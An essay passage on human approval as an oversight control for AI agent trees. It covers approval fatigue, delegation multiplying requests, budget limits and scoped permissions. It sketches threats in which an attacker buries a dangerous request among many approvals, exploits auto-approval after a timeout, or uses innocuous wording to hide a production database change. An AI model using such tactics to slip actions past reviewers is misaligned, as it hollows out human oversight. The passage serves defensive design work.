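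When a fixed rule would be too blunt, the usual alternative is to ask a person for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the study that introduced SoundGate, notes that regulators are beginning to require evidence of human oversight. But people stop reading requests when there are too many, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

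Delegation increases the number of approval requests. Nguyen and colleagues describe a workflow in which five agents turn one operation into five approvals. At one approval per agent, the tree of 121 agents would produce 121 requests. An attacker could hide a dangerous request among them, or send it on a Friday evening if the software approves requests automatically after a timeout. The reviewer may not recognise the danger from the wording, since "Update customer record" can stand for a direct change to a production database. Nguyen and colleagues present these as threats, not as recorded attacks. A simple remedy for the timeout problem is to treat an unanswered request as refused.

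It is better to ask people for approval less often and have each approval cover more. A person could approve a budget, a list of recipients and a deadline once, and the framework could enforce them for every agent in the tree. The person would then need to answer only requests to go beyond those limits. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar future arrangement, in which routine steps run unattended and people decide only the consequential or uncertain ones. Approving limits in advance depends on somebody setting sensible ones at the start, when they know least about what the job will need.

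Tighter limits also make agents less useful. The Forum sees promise in granting each permission only for the task at hand and revoking it afterwards, but an assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would then need the same permission each time. An email agent that can't send email is safe, but its user has to do most of the work. Tight limits are easier to justify for payments and deletions than for edits that the user can review and undo.

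A strict budget can waste money. If an agent has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget and its next call is blocked, the owner may have paid for nearly all of a job and have nothing usable. The framework should save the work so far and reserve enough money for one last call, in which the model can record what it has done and what remains. The owner can then decide whether to pay for the rest.
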